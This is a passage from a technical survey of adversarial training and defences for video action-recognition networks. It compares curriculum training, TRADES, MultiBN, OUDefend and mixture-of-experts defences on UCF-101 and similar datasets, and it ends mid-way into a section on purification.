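| AAT | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
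| CAT, increasing | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| CAT, decreasing | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.61% | 5.40% |

Compared with training at a fixed budget of 8/255, CAT with increasing attack strength has 3 points less clean accuracy and 5.9 points more robust accuracy when tested at that strength. AAT loses 9.6 points of clean accuracy and gains 2.4 points of robust accuracy. A fixed budget of 12/255 is a more informative comparison for CAT, because its attacks end at that strength. CAT then has 26.8 points more clean accuracy and 11.4 points more robust accuracy at 8/255, which again suggests that strong attacks do most harm at the start of training.

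The decreasing curriculum fits the same explanation. Its clean accuracy is 13.3 points lower than the increasing curriculum's, even though it ends with unaltered videos, which should favour clean accuracy. Training on strong attacks first may have damaged the pretrained features in ways that later epochs didn't repair. The decreasing curriculum's low robust accuracy is less surprising, because a network can lose its robustness when it is no longer trained on attacks.

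Ngnawé and colleagues propose expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, to compare networks that balance clean and robust accuracy differently. A rough estimate for UCF-101, using linear interpolation between the measured accuracies from 0 to 12/255, is 34% for fixed training at 8/255, fixed training at 4/255 and steps of 0.9/255, and 33.5% for AAT. These four methods mostly gain clean accuracy by losing robust accuracy, or the reverse. Increasing CAT reaches 37.5%, so it improves the overall balance. However, each result appears to come from a single training run, and differences between random seeds could account for part of the gain.

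### Robust overfitting

CAT doesn't prevent overfitting. Kinfu and Vidal plotted accuracy on training and validation videos during the increasing curriculum, and the gap between the two kept growing. They attribute this to stronger attacks, but the budget and the number of updates rose together, so their effects can't be separated from the plot. A growing gap is also weaker evidence of robust overfitting than a fall in robust accuracy on new videos would be.

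UCF-101 makes overfitting likely because it has only about 94 training videos per class (9,537 in total), compared with 5,000 training images per class in CIFAR-10. Adversarial training creates a new perturbation each time it reuses a video, but the person, room and camera angle stay the same. A network can therefore learn to resist perturbations of the training scenes without becoming robust on others.

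The simplest precaution is to measure robust accuracy on held-out videos during training and keep the best version of the network. On UCF-101, the held-out set should consist of whole groups of related videos. Otherwise the same person or background will appear in both the training and held-out videos, and the measurement will miss much of the overfitting.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Even well-run adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Wang, Ding and Wang summarise two related explanations. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness can conflict for some kinds of data, whatever the training method. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that predict the label well but change under small perturbations.

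*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes data for which the most robust classifier is less accurate on clean inputs than other classifiers can be. Suppose each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 90% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each with random noise of standard deviation 1 around a mean of +0.02 or −0.02, depending on the label. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the correct sign 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.04 can reverse all the weak means, which reduces the average's accuracy to 2.3%. The strong feature stays correct 90% of the time because such a small change can't flip its sign. The most robust classifier therefore uses only the strong feature, and its clean accuracy is at least 7.7 points below the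 best possible.

A video clip can contain millions of values, so it can hold many such weak features. Wang and colleagues found that a 3D CNN trained with PGD-AT tolerates fine-grained noise better than an ordinarily trained one, which suggests that adversarial training makes the network rely less on fine detail. But this does not mean that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the data. People can still name the action after a faint perturbation, so the visible content is enough to identify it. To the extent that this holds, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, and the difficulty is in finding it.

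Preetum Nakkiran similarly attributes the lost accuracy to the available classifiers being too simple, according to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026). Robust classification may need a more complicated decision boundary than ordinary classification, and a network that can't represent that boundary has to give up some accuracy.

A lack of data could have the same effect. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites work in which extra unlabelled data improves robustness. One network labels the new examples, and adversarial training then treats these labels as correct. But more data does not always remove the loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a simplified Transformer and artificial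 data, adversarial training can leave clean error a constant amount above its minimum even with unlimited examples.

### The TRADES decomposition

TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with the choice between the two kinds of accuracy. It divides the robust error, the share of videos that a classifier gets wrong under attack, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

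The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unaltered videos that the network misclassifies. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it classifies correctly when unaltered but misclassifies after a perturbation within the budget. Kinfu and Vidal's network trained with steps of 8/255 has a natural error of 35.9% and a boundary error of 40.8% at 8/255. The network trained with the best step size has errors of 71.2% and 14.9%. The attack changes fewer of the second network's correct predictions, mainly because that network classifies far fewer unaltered videos correctly.

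TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(F(X;\theta),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(F(X+\delta;\theta),F(X;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered clip. In the second, D measures how much the prediction for the perturbed clip differs from the prediction for the original. A larger β gives more weight to robustness. The second term doesn't involve the correct label, so training can also use unlabelled videos.

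A mathematical bound supports this design. Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025), in *FrameShield*, write it as

$$R_{\text{rob}} - R^{*}_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_L - R_L^{*}\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta} D\big]$$

where $R^{*}_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest possible natural error, $R_L$ the average loss on unaltered inputs, $R_L^{*}$ its lowest possible value and ψ a function that never decreases. If a network has nearly the lowest possible clean loss and its predictions hardly change under attack, its robust error can't be much higher than the best possible clean error. The bound doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

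### Which explanations fit video

Wang and colleagues' experiments allow a comparison between two datasets. These are clean accuracies:

| Network | UCF-101, ordinary | UCF-101, PGD-AT | HMDB-51, ordinary | HMDB-51, PGD-AT | HMDB-51, VFAT-WS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18 | 51.10% | 42.53% | 37.93% | 15.72% | 36.90% |
| 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 50.44% | 40.00% | 37.12% | 15.42% | 36.68% |
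| Video Swin | 59.89% | 40.22% | 49.59% | 18.52% | 48.04% |

Networks trained with PGD-AT lost 17% to 33% of their clean accuracy on UCF-101 and 58% to 63% on HMDB-51. HMDB-51 has about half as many videos and half as many classes as UCF-101, so the number of videos per class is similar. Accuracy is also lower on HMDB-51 after ordinary training, which suggests that it is simply the harder dataset. This fits the finding by Ngnawé and colleagues that the loss of accuracy varies more with the task than with the network.

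On HMDB-51, 3D ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT has 15.72% accuracy on unaltered videos but 26.42% under a PGD attack with a budget of 10/255. An effective attack on the same videos should not raise accuracy, so the clean result may be too low.

VFAT-WS, the single-step method with augmentation and consistency losses, has clean accuracy within 1.6 points of ordinary training on all three networks. Robustness on this dataset therefore doesn't require losing as much clean accuracy as PGD-AT does. Augmentation probably helps, which would support the view that varied data is in short supply, but VFAT-WS also trains against a weaker attack, which may also explain the smaller loss.

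There is less evidence that the networks are too simple. If that were the main problem, one might expect Video Swin to lose less clean accuracy than the small 3D CNNs, but it lost the most on both datasets. But transformers tend to need more data, so a shortage of data could hide any benefit from a more flexible network. The video results fit best with a combination of scarce data and difficult optimisation.

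### How pretraining changes the comparison

Kinfu and Vidal's network lost 28 percentage points of clean accuracy in adversarial training, while Wang and colleagues' 3D ResNet-18 lost fewer than nine. Kinfu and Vidal's network was still far more accurate afterwards, at 64.1% compared with 42.5%. It had more accuracy to lose because it started much higher, having been pretrained on Kinetics-700, whereas Wang and colleagues' network probably was not.

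Pretraining seems to help robust accuracy less than clean accuracy. Kinfu and Vidal's network, trained with steps of 8/255, keeps 36% of its correct predictions under PGD at 8/255. Wang and colleagues' 3D ResNet-18 keeps 72% under AutoAttack at 10/255, even though the budget is larger and AutoAttack is usually stronger than PGD. This may be partly because a network that never learned fragile features can't lose accuracy when an attack disrupts them. But the two groups also used different networks, attack code and, apparently, test sets, and neither trained the same network with and without pretraining.

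Kinfu and Vidal pretrained their network on unattacked videos, so it had to learn all its robustness from a few thousand videos afterward. Pretraining on attacked videos might preserve more clean accuracy, but on Kinetics-700 it would require far more computation than the published video experiments used.

### Results from anomaly detection

Nafez and colleagues studied a related task, video anomaly detection, in which a system scores each part of a surveillance video by how abnormal it looks. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that an abnormal frame scores higher than a normal one. Random scores give 50%, and values below 50% mean the attack has reversed the ranking.

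FrameShield, a system by Nafez and colleagues, divides each video into chunks of 16 frames and fine-tunes a pretrained video model on them. Many training videos have only one label for the whole video, so an earlier version of the model first predicts which chunks are abnormal. The system also creates artificial anomalies, whose labels are certain, by distorting a moving region of a normal video. They trained the model with ten-step PGD and tested it with 1,000 steps, both at a budget of 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual 8/255.

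They also trained FrameShield without attacks and with a version of TRADES:

| Dataset | Ordinary: clean | PGD: clean | PGD: attacked | TRADES: clean | TRADES: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | 97.4% | 89.5% | 87.1% | 93.2% | 78.9% |
| TAD (traffic) | 93.4% | 85.1% | 77.2% | 90.1% | 61.5% |
| UCF-Crime | 87.8% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 82.4% | 67.1% |
| MSAD | 86.3% | 78.9% | 76.2% | 80.5% | 64.8% |

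With ordinary training, AUROC under attack was below 10% on every dataset. Adversarial training lowered AUROC by 7 to 8 points on unaltered video and raised it by about 70 points or more under attack. TRADES recovered 1.6 to 5 of the points lost on unaltered video but reduced the gain under attack by 8 to 16 points. Nafez and colleagues report only one version of TRADES, and a different weight β might give a better balance.

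Results on ShanghaiTech suggest that uncertain labels cause much of the clean loss, although the paper describes it as intrinsic to adversarial training. With true frame labels, adversarial training lowered clean AUROC from 98.1% to 95.4%, a loss of 2.7 points instead of 7.9. Robustness was also higher, at 90.1%. On the abnormal videos alone, which are harder to score, the clean loss was still 12 points with true labels.

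Training with larger perturbations made the results much worse. With true labels, training at 1/255 reduced clean AUROC to 68.1%, and training at 2/255 reduced it to 63.4%. Both models were also far less robust than the one trained at 0.5/255, even though the test attack was weaker than their training attacks. As in Kinfu and Vidal's poor runs, clean accuracy and robustness fell together. Nafez and colleagues blame the large size of video inputs, but that can't be the whole reason, because Kinfu and Vidal trained usable video networks at 8/255.

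Nafez and colleagues also tried raising the budget gradually from 0.1/255 to 2/255, and report no significant improvement over a fixed budget of 0.5/255. Because these runs end at different strengths, the result doesn't show that curriculum training is ineffective. On ShanghaiTech, the gradual increase gave 88.1% clean AUROC, whereas a fixed budget of 2/255 gave 63.4% despite better labels. Starting with a small budget therefore seems to have prevented the failure, as it did for Ngnawé and colleagues. The tests at 0.5/255 don't show whether it also improved robustness to larger perturbations.

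### Setting a limit on the clean loss

Methods are easier to compare when they lose the same amount of clean accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) set a limit on this loss before the experiments. The study used still images, and its models identify where a photo was taken by retrieving the most similar photo from a database. Accuracy is the share of queries for which the top result shows the right place. During training, the researchers kept the most robust version of each model that had lost no more than five points of clean accuracy on validation images.

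Plain adversarial training produced no model within this limit, although it used the same gradual increase in perturbation budget as the proposed method, ARAFT. ARAFT stayed within the limit on both networks, and its robust accuracy, averaged over budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, was 47.3% on one and 55.3% on the other. Plain adversarial training exceeded these averages only when it lost 13 to 14 points of clean accuracy.

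The main difference is an extra loss term that Kira and colleagues call an anchor:

$$\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the features that the new network produces for the attacked image, and $f_0(x)$ is those that the original pretrained network produces for the unaltered one. The anchor trains the new network to match the original features even under attack, so the same objective builds robustness and preserves what was learned in pretraining. Without the anchor, clean accuracy fell by 11.1 points. Plain adversarial training was still six to nine points more robust on average on the test images at 4/255, so the anchor doesn't remove the trade-off.

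On video, the anchor would require one extra forward pass per batch, which is about 3% more computation than ten-step PGD-AT, plus memory for the original network. The anchor would be most useful when the original network is already accurate, as in Kinfu and Vidal's experiments. None of their networks in the two tables above would meet a five-point limit on lost clean accuracy, since even the most accurate one lost 19.4 points.

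Kira and colleagues also fine-tuned one network without any attack, to separate the accuracy lost through further training from the accuracy lost by making the network robust. This fine-tuning alone lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points on one test set and 6.5 on another. ARAFT lowered clean accuracy by about two points in total on a test set of city photos, but by 17 to 24 points on two sets with large changes in season or lighting. The UCF-101 and HMDB-51 experiments measure clean accuracy on test videos from the same dataset as the training videos, so the loss on footage from other sources could be larger.

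## Training against several kinds of attack

PGD-AT protects a network against small changes to every pixel value, but an attacker can use a sticker or a border instead. Lo and Patel measured how well protection against one kind of perturbation carries over to others. They fine-tuned a pretrained 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF-101 four times, each time against a different attack, and tested every network against all four attacks. The clips had 40 frames of 112 × 112 pixels, and each attack took five steps. PGD could change each colour value by at most 4/255. The other three attacks could change colour values by any amount, but only within a 30 × 30 rectangle, a ten-pixel border or, for the salt-and-pepper attack, 100 scattered pixels per frame.

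| Trained on | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered videos | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| PGD | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% |
| Rectangle | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% |
| Border | 84.6% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 83.5% | 36.9% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 69.5% |

Each network resisted the attack it was trained on better than the other networks did. PGD training also worked well against salt-and-pepper noise, but did not protect the network against borders. Adversarial training lowers the loss only for perturbations in the set that the attack searches. A sticker that changes pixel values by 100 levels is far outside a budget of 4/255, and a PGD perturbation is outside the set of rectangles because it alters the whole frame, so a low loss on one set does not guarantee a low loss on the other.

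The strength of the attacks may explain part of the failure. If a colour value can move by about 128 levels on average before it reaches 0 or 255, the salt-and-pepper attack changes values by about 1 level averaged over the whole frame. PGD changes them by up to 4, the rectangle by about 9 and the border by about 42. The accuracy of the PGD-trained network falls in the same order. But strength can't explain why the rectangle-trained network reached only 12.5% under PGD. That network could learn to ignore one corrupted region and rely on the rest of the frame, whereas PGD alters every region.

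Training against rectangle attacks protected networks from border attacks much better than the reverse. The border is always in the same place, so a network can resist it by ignoring the edges of the frame, which doesn't help against a rectangle in the middle.

### AVG, MAX and MSD

The obvious remedy is to train on several attacks at once. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed two objectives for this in 2019. Let $\mathcal{S}_i$ be the set of perturbations that attack i may use, with N attacks in total. AVG adds up the losses under all the attacks:

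$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}_i} L\big(F(X+\delta_i;\theta),y\big)\Big]$$

MAX keeps only the attack that causes the highest loss on each clip:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le N}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}_i} L\big(F(X+\delta_i;\theta),y\big)\Big]$$

Suppose one network has a loss of 1.0 under both PGD and rectangles, and another has a loss of 0.2 under PGD and 1.5 under rectangles. The second network is better under AVG because its total loss is lower (1.7 compared with 2.0), but the first is better under MAX because its worst loss is lower (1.0 compared with 1.5).

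MSD, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines the attacks within each step. From the current perturbation $\delta^{(t)}$, it tries one step of every attack and keeps the result with the highest loss:

$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\underset{\delta\in\{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N\}}{\arg\max}\;L\big(F(X+\delta;\theta),y\big),\qquad \delta_i=\Pi_i\big(\delta^{(t)}+s_i\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the step that attack $i$ would take, and $\Pi_i$ is the projection onto that attack's allowed set. The network then trains on the single perturbation that remains after the last step.

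The three objectives differ in how much computation they add. AVG runs N full attacks and needs a training pass for each, or N(K + 1) forward-backward passes per batch with K attack steps. MAX also runs N attacks but trains on only one result per clip, after N forward passes to compare the losses. MSD can use the same gradient for all the candidate steps and then needs N forward passes to choose among them. If a forward pass takes a third of the computation of a forward-backward pass, five-step attacks need approximately the following numbers of forward-backward passes:

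| Attacks | AVG | MAX | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PGD-AT) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 22.3 | 12.7 |

The entry for one attack leaves out the comparisons because it doesn't need them. Lo and Patel also trained on unaltered clips with all three objectives, which adds one more pass.

Single-step attacks would require less computation, but they work poorly for training against sparse perturbations, which change only a few pixels. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found that on images this training leads to catastrophic overfitting because a single step chooses poor pixel locations. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), a multi-step attack, is efficient enough for adversarial training against sparse perturbations. Kinfu and Vidal use one attack with varying budgets instead of several attacks, and report that this also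 improves robustness to other attack types.

### MultiBN: a separate normalisation for each group

Lo and Patel argue that mixed training works poorly partly because clean and attacked videos produce different feature statistics inside the network. Most 3D CNNs contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature z:

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

In training, the mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the current batch, while γ and β are learned. At test time the layer uses averages of μ and σ that it stored during training. If a feature has a mean of 0 on clean clips and 2 on attacked ones, and training uses equal numbers of each, the stored mean will be about 1, which is wrong for both groups.

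MultiBN, Lo and Patel's defence, gives every normalisation layer three branches, each with its own μ, σ, γ and β. One is for clean clips, one for norm-bounded attacks and one for physically realisable attacks. The convolutional filters are the same for all three. Training proceeds as follows:

1. For each batch, PGD and the rectangle attack each produce a perturbed version of the clips.
2. A selector, which is a separate 3D ResNet-18, classifies every clip as clean, norm-bounded or physically realisable.
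3. Each normalisation layer computes the outputs of all three branches and adds them up, weighted by the selector's scores.
4. The update lowers the classification loss on the clean and attacked clips, plus 0.1 times the selector's own loss.

The selector uses weights because choosing a single branch outright would block the gradients needed for joint training. The weight of branch k comes from the Gumbel-softmax function:

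$$\rho_k=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_k+G_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+G_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the selector's score, $G_k$ a random number and τ a temperature that controls how close the weights come to all or nothing. Lo and Patel set τ to 1. Without the random terms, scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would then give exactly those weights, and a fifth of the output would come from the wrong branches.

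The extra branches add few weights to the network. The selector, a 3D ResNet-18, adds about 33 million and also has to run on every clip at test time.

Lo and Patel trained MultiBN, AVG, MAX and MSD on PGD and rectangles. Borders and salt-and-pepper noise were "unforeseen" attacks that appeared only in testing. They also included a version of TRADES that adds up the losses for both training attacks. The last column gives the share of videos that the network classified correctly in all five conditions:

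| Method | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border (unforeseen) | Salt-and-pepper (unforeseen) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.3% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 42.2% | 1.9% |
| AVG | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| MAX | 72.8% | 32.5% | 31.0% | 5.8% | 49.4% | 5.5% |
| MSD | 70.2% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 56.0% | 0.7% |
| MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |
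| MultiBN, correct branch given | 83.7% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 40.7% |

AVG is the closest comparison for MultiBN because it trains on the same clean and attacked clips. MultiBN's clean accuracy is 5.3 points higher, and it classifies twice as many videos correctly in all five conditions. MSD's robustness resembles that of the network trained only on PGD. MSD's rule may have chosen the PGD step nearly every time, which would have left few rectangles in training.

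MultiBN also beats AVG on another network, 3D Wide ResNet-50, where it classifies 37.8% of videos correctly in all five conditions, compared with 3.5% for AVG. On HMDB-51 the figures are only 5.0% and 1.4%, and MultiBN's accuracy under the border attack drops to 7.8%. On CIFAR-10 images, MultiBN loses almost no clean accuracy (94.2%, compared with 94.3% for the undefended network), but it leads MAX by 3.2 points in the combined measure.

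The unforeseen attacks are a fairly easy test of generalisation, because each belongs to the same group as one of the training attacks, and PGD and rectangle training had already given single networks some protection against them. A flickering colour offset or a slight rotation would be a better test, since it is less clear which branch the selector should choose for them. MultiBN also depends on batch normalisation, while TimeSformer and Video Swin use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each input and stores no averages. The method would need changes to work with these models.

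### Attacking the selector

The last row of the table gives the results when the researchers choose the correct branch themselves. With the automatic selector, clean accuracy is 9.5 points lower. Wrong choices alone are unlikely to cause so large a drop, because even the least suitable branch classifies 79.0% of clean videos correctly. Mixing the branches' outputs or training the branches jointly with the selector probably contributes.

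A wrong choice matters much more under attack. Lo and Patel sent every video through each branch in turn and computed the attack on that same branch:

| Branch | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.7% | 21.3% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 23.8% |
| Norm-bounded | 79.0% | 46.4% | 7.7% | 1.9% | 60.4% |
| Physically realisable | 83.0% | 23.5% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 26.6% |

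An attacker who could force a video with a rectangle into the norm-bounded branch, while also attacking that branch, could therefore reduce accuracy from 65.6% to 7.7%. To test the selector, Lo and Patel built an adaptive attack that raises the classification loss and the selector's loss together:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;L\big(F(X+\delta;\theta),y\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{sel}}(X+\delta)$$

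Accuracy rose under all four attacks as λ moved away from zero, so adding the extra term weakened the attacks. Lo and Patel conclude that the adaptive attack fails to break MultiBN.

That result is only limited evidence that the selector is robust. The ordinary attack already computes its gradient through the selector, so it can mislead the selector whenever doing so raises the classification loss. The added term rewards any wrong choice, including branches that are no easier to fool, and uses part of the same small budget. A stronger test would pick the weakest branch for each attack, push the selector towards it and take more than five steps. The single-branch results suggest how low accuracy might fall, but the drop could be smaller because an attacker has to fool both the selector and the classifier with the same perturbation.

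### OUDefend: restoring features inside the network

OUDefend (OUD in the training-time comparison) defends against different attacks by restoring the features they disturb. In *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020) insert a small restoration network after the fourth block of a 3D ResNet-18 and train the whole system adversarially.

Restoration networks usually shrink the feature maps and then enlarge them again. After the height and width are halved, a filter three positions wide covers six positions of the original map. These undercomplete representations capture the overall scene but lose detail. An overcomplete branch enlarges the maps first, so the same filter covers only 1.5 original positions and captures local detail. OUDefend uses both branches, with six convolutional layers in the overcomplete one and two in the undercomplete one.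 It first reduces the number of feature channels to save computation, then combines the outputs of both branches and adds the result to the original features.

Lo and colleagues tested it on UCF-101 with five-step attacks. For PGD, the budget was 4/255 and the step size was 1/255, the value Kinfu and Vidal's formula gives. Two other attacks were MultAV, which multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them, and an ℓ2 version of PGD.

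| Attack | Undefended | PGD-AT or equivalent | OUDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (ℓ∞) | 2.56% | 33.94% | 34.18% |
| PGD (ℓ2) | 3.25% | 35.05% | 35.32% |
| MultAV | 7.19% | 47.00% | 47.63% |
| Rectangle | 0.16% | 41.29% | 42.00% |
| Border | 0.24% | 74.81% | 81.76% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 4.39% | 55.99% | 56.25% |

Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. OUDefend adds 0.24 points under PGD, or about nine videos if the test set is the usual 3,783, and a difference that small is well within sampling error. Its average gain over the six attacks is 1.5 points, but this falls to 0.4 when the border attack is excluded. After training against the border attack, images of the features show almost no activity at the edges of the frame, so the network seems to have learned to ignore that area.

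Each entry in the last two columns comes from a separate network trained and tested on the same attack, so the results don't show that one OUDefend network can resist all six attacks. The reported clean accuracies, 77.90% with OUDefend and 76.90% without it, come from networks trained on clean videos, so they don't measure how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

OUDefend compares more favourably with other restoration modules. Cihang Xie's denoising blocks, designed for images, lowered accuracy under PGD to 31.48% in a 3D version and 30.19% when they processed each frame separately. Without its overcomplete branch, OUDefend reached 33.15%, slightly less than adversarial training alone.

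### Training on sparse and spatial perturbations

PGD-AT also does not cover perturbations that shift pixels instead of adding noise. Mu and colleagues found that their one-frame attack, DeepSAVA, could survive video compression because the shifts remain after compression removes the added noise. The attack alternates between choosing a frame and using gradient steps to compute the shifts and noise for it. It chooses the frame by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next one.

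The choice of frame matters for I3D. When the attack always altered the first frame, noise alone fooled I3D on 10.1% of UCF-101 videos, shifts alone on 30.0% and both together on 47.6%. When the search chose the frame, the combined attack succeeded on 99.9%. The choice mattered much less for a recurrent network, where the success rate was 56.2% with the first frame and 57.2% with the selected one.

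Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing robustness in video recognition models* that adversarial training with DeepSAVA produces more robust classifiers than training with PGD. The comparison probably depends heavily on which attack is used for testing, because in Lo and Patel's experiments the network trained on an attack always resisted it better than the other networks did. The code that Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2021) released as *DeepSAVA* covers an image network applied to frames, a recurrent network, and I3D. The recurrent network learns from features that the adversarially trained image network extracts, and isn't itself attacked during training.

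Frame selection makes the full attack slow. In the 2021 experiments it took 16.1 seconds per video, compared with 70.4 seconds for trying every frame. At 16.1 seconds each, one pass over the 9,537 training videos of UCF-101 would take almost 43 hours, and 40 epochs would take 71 days. Processing several videos in parallel or choosing frames less carefully would reduce the time, but choosing a frame at random would probably make the attack on I3D much weaker.

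### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models have a selector as part of their ordinary design. They contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that decides which of them should process each clip. With M experts, the prediction is

$$F(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i(X)\,E_i(X)$$

where $E_i(X)$ is the output of expert i and $w_i(X)$ the weight from the router. If the router gives all but one expert a weight of zero, only that expert has to run, so the model can have many weights without a matching increase in computation.

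Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, studied models with four 3D ResNet-18 experts, of which the router chooses one per clip. The work comes from the group behind VFAT-WS and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They first trained a model with ordinary adversarial training and then attacked its parts separately and together. It classified 49.8% of clean UCF-101 videos correctly, and these are its accuracies at a budget of 8/255:

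| Target | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Router | PGD | 42.2% |
| Router | New attack, towards the least trusted expert | 18.1% |
| Experts | PGD | 32.0% |
| Experts | New attack | 28.1% |
| Whole model | PGD | 22.1% |
| Whole model | New attack | 15.1% |
| Router and whole model | New joint attack | 5.0% |

The new attacks differ from PGD in two ways. They take smaller steps on frames with large gradients, and they add a sensitivity term to the loss:

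$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MSE}\big(F(X),F(X+\delta)\big)}{\mathrm{MSE}(X,X+\delta)}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference, so this ratio is large when a small perturbation changes the output a lot. Together, the two changes lowered accuracy under attack from 22.1% to 15.1%, and attacking the router as well lowered it by another ten points.

The joint attack is stronger because the router and experts depend on each other. If a perturbation only redirects the clip, the new expert may still classify it correctly, and if it only makes the original expert misclassify the clip, the router may send the altered clip to another expert. The joint attack raises the final classification loss while pushing the router towards the expert with the lowest router confidence, which Wang and colleagues assume is also the most vulnerable. Targeting that expert seems to help, since it lowered accuracy by 5.4 points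 more than only pushing the router away from its original choice.

Their defence, J-TLAT, trains in three stages in every epoch:

1. It attacks the router and trains it to keep its original choice.
2. It uses the attacked router to find two vulnerable experts and trains them on attacks of their own.
3. It attacks and trains the whole model.

TLAT, a simpler version, performs only the last stage. The table compares both with earlier methods at a budget of 8/255. The dense model has no router, and the computation is for one forward pass, in billions of operations:

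| Model and training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Joint attack | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, PGD-AT | 54.5% | 24.8% | 23.3% | – | 4.79 |
| Experts, PGD-AT | 49.2% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 6.2% | 1.83 |
| Experts, OUDefend | 51.7% | 15.2% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 19.94 |
| Experts, AAT | 49.7% | 23.1% | 22.2% | 0.0% | 1.83 |
| Experts, TLAT | 51.7% | 30.2% | 22.6% | 9.8% | 1.83 |
| Experts, J-TLAT | 54.3% | 36.4% | 34.3% | 34.0% | 1.83 |

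J-TLAT has nearly the same clean accuracy as the dense model with 62% less computation. Its accuracy under the joint attack drops to 22.0% at a budget of 14/255, which is still far higher than the other methods' accuracy at 8/255. The test set again appears to have only 910 videos, but J-TLAT's lead is too large to be sampling error. OUDefend needs almost 11 times as much computation as the plain expert model. It has few weights, but processing its enlarged feature maps takes a lot of computation, which helps explain its long training times.

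The three-stage training procedure accounts for much of the gain. With ordinary PGD in all three stages, the model reached about 28% accuracy under PGD at 10/255, compared with 18.5% for plain adversarial training and 33.6% for the full J-TLAT method. Part of J-TLAT's lead may also depend on when the models are compared, because the plain model's robustness collapsed during a 70-epoch run while J-TLAT's held up.

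J-TLAT's accuracy under the router attack stays between 51.8% and 52.4% for every budget from 8/255 to 14/255. The router may have become very robust, but accuracy would also stay flat if the router sent nearly every clip to the same expert, because no perturbation could then change its choice. In that case, the model would amount to a single network with three unused experts.

The lower computation applies only to the finished model. In each training epoch, J-TLAT runs three rounds of attacks and updates, while PGD-AT runs one. The router's round should take less computation because the router is small, but the other two run attacks through the experts. If each round covers the whole training set, an epoch takes at least about twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training of the same model.

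## Cleaning the video before classification

Purification cleans a video X with a purifier P before passing it to the classifier F, so the prediction becomes F(P(X)). Unlike adversarial training, it can leave the classifier's weights unchanged. The same purifier can therefore protect a classifier that can't be retrained, or several classifiers at once, but it has to run on every video.

An ordinary attack on such a system computes the perturbation using the classifier alone. An adaptive attack targets the purifier and the classifier together. Computing gradients through the purifier can be impossible or take too much memory, so attackers often use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the purifier normally but treats it as P(X) = X when computing the gradient. If the purifier is random, they also average the gradient over several runs (expectation over transformation,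 or EOT).

### A generator that removes perturbations

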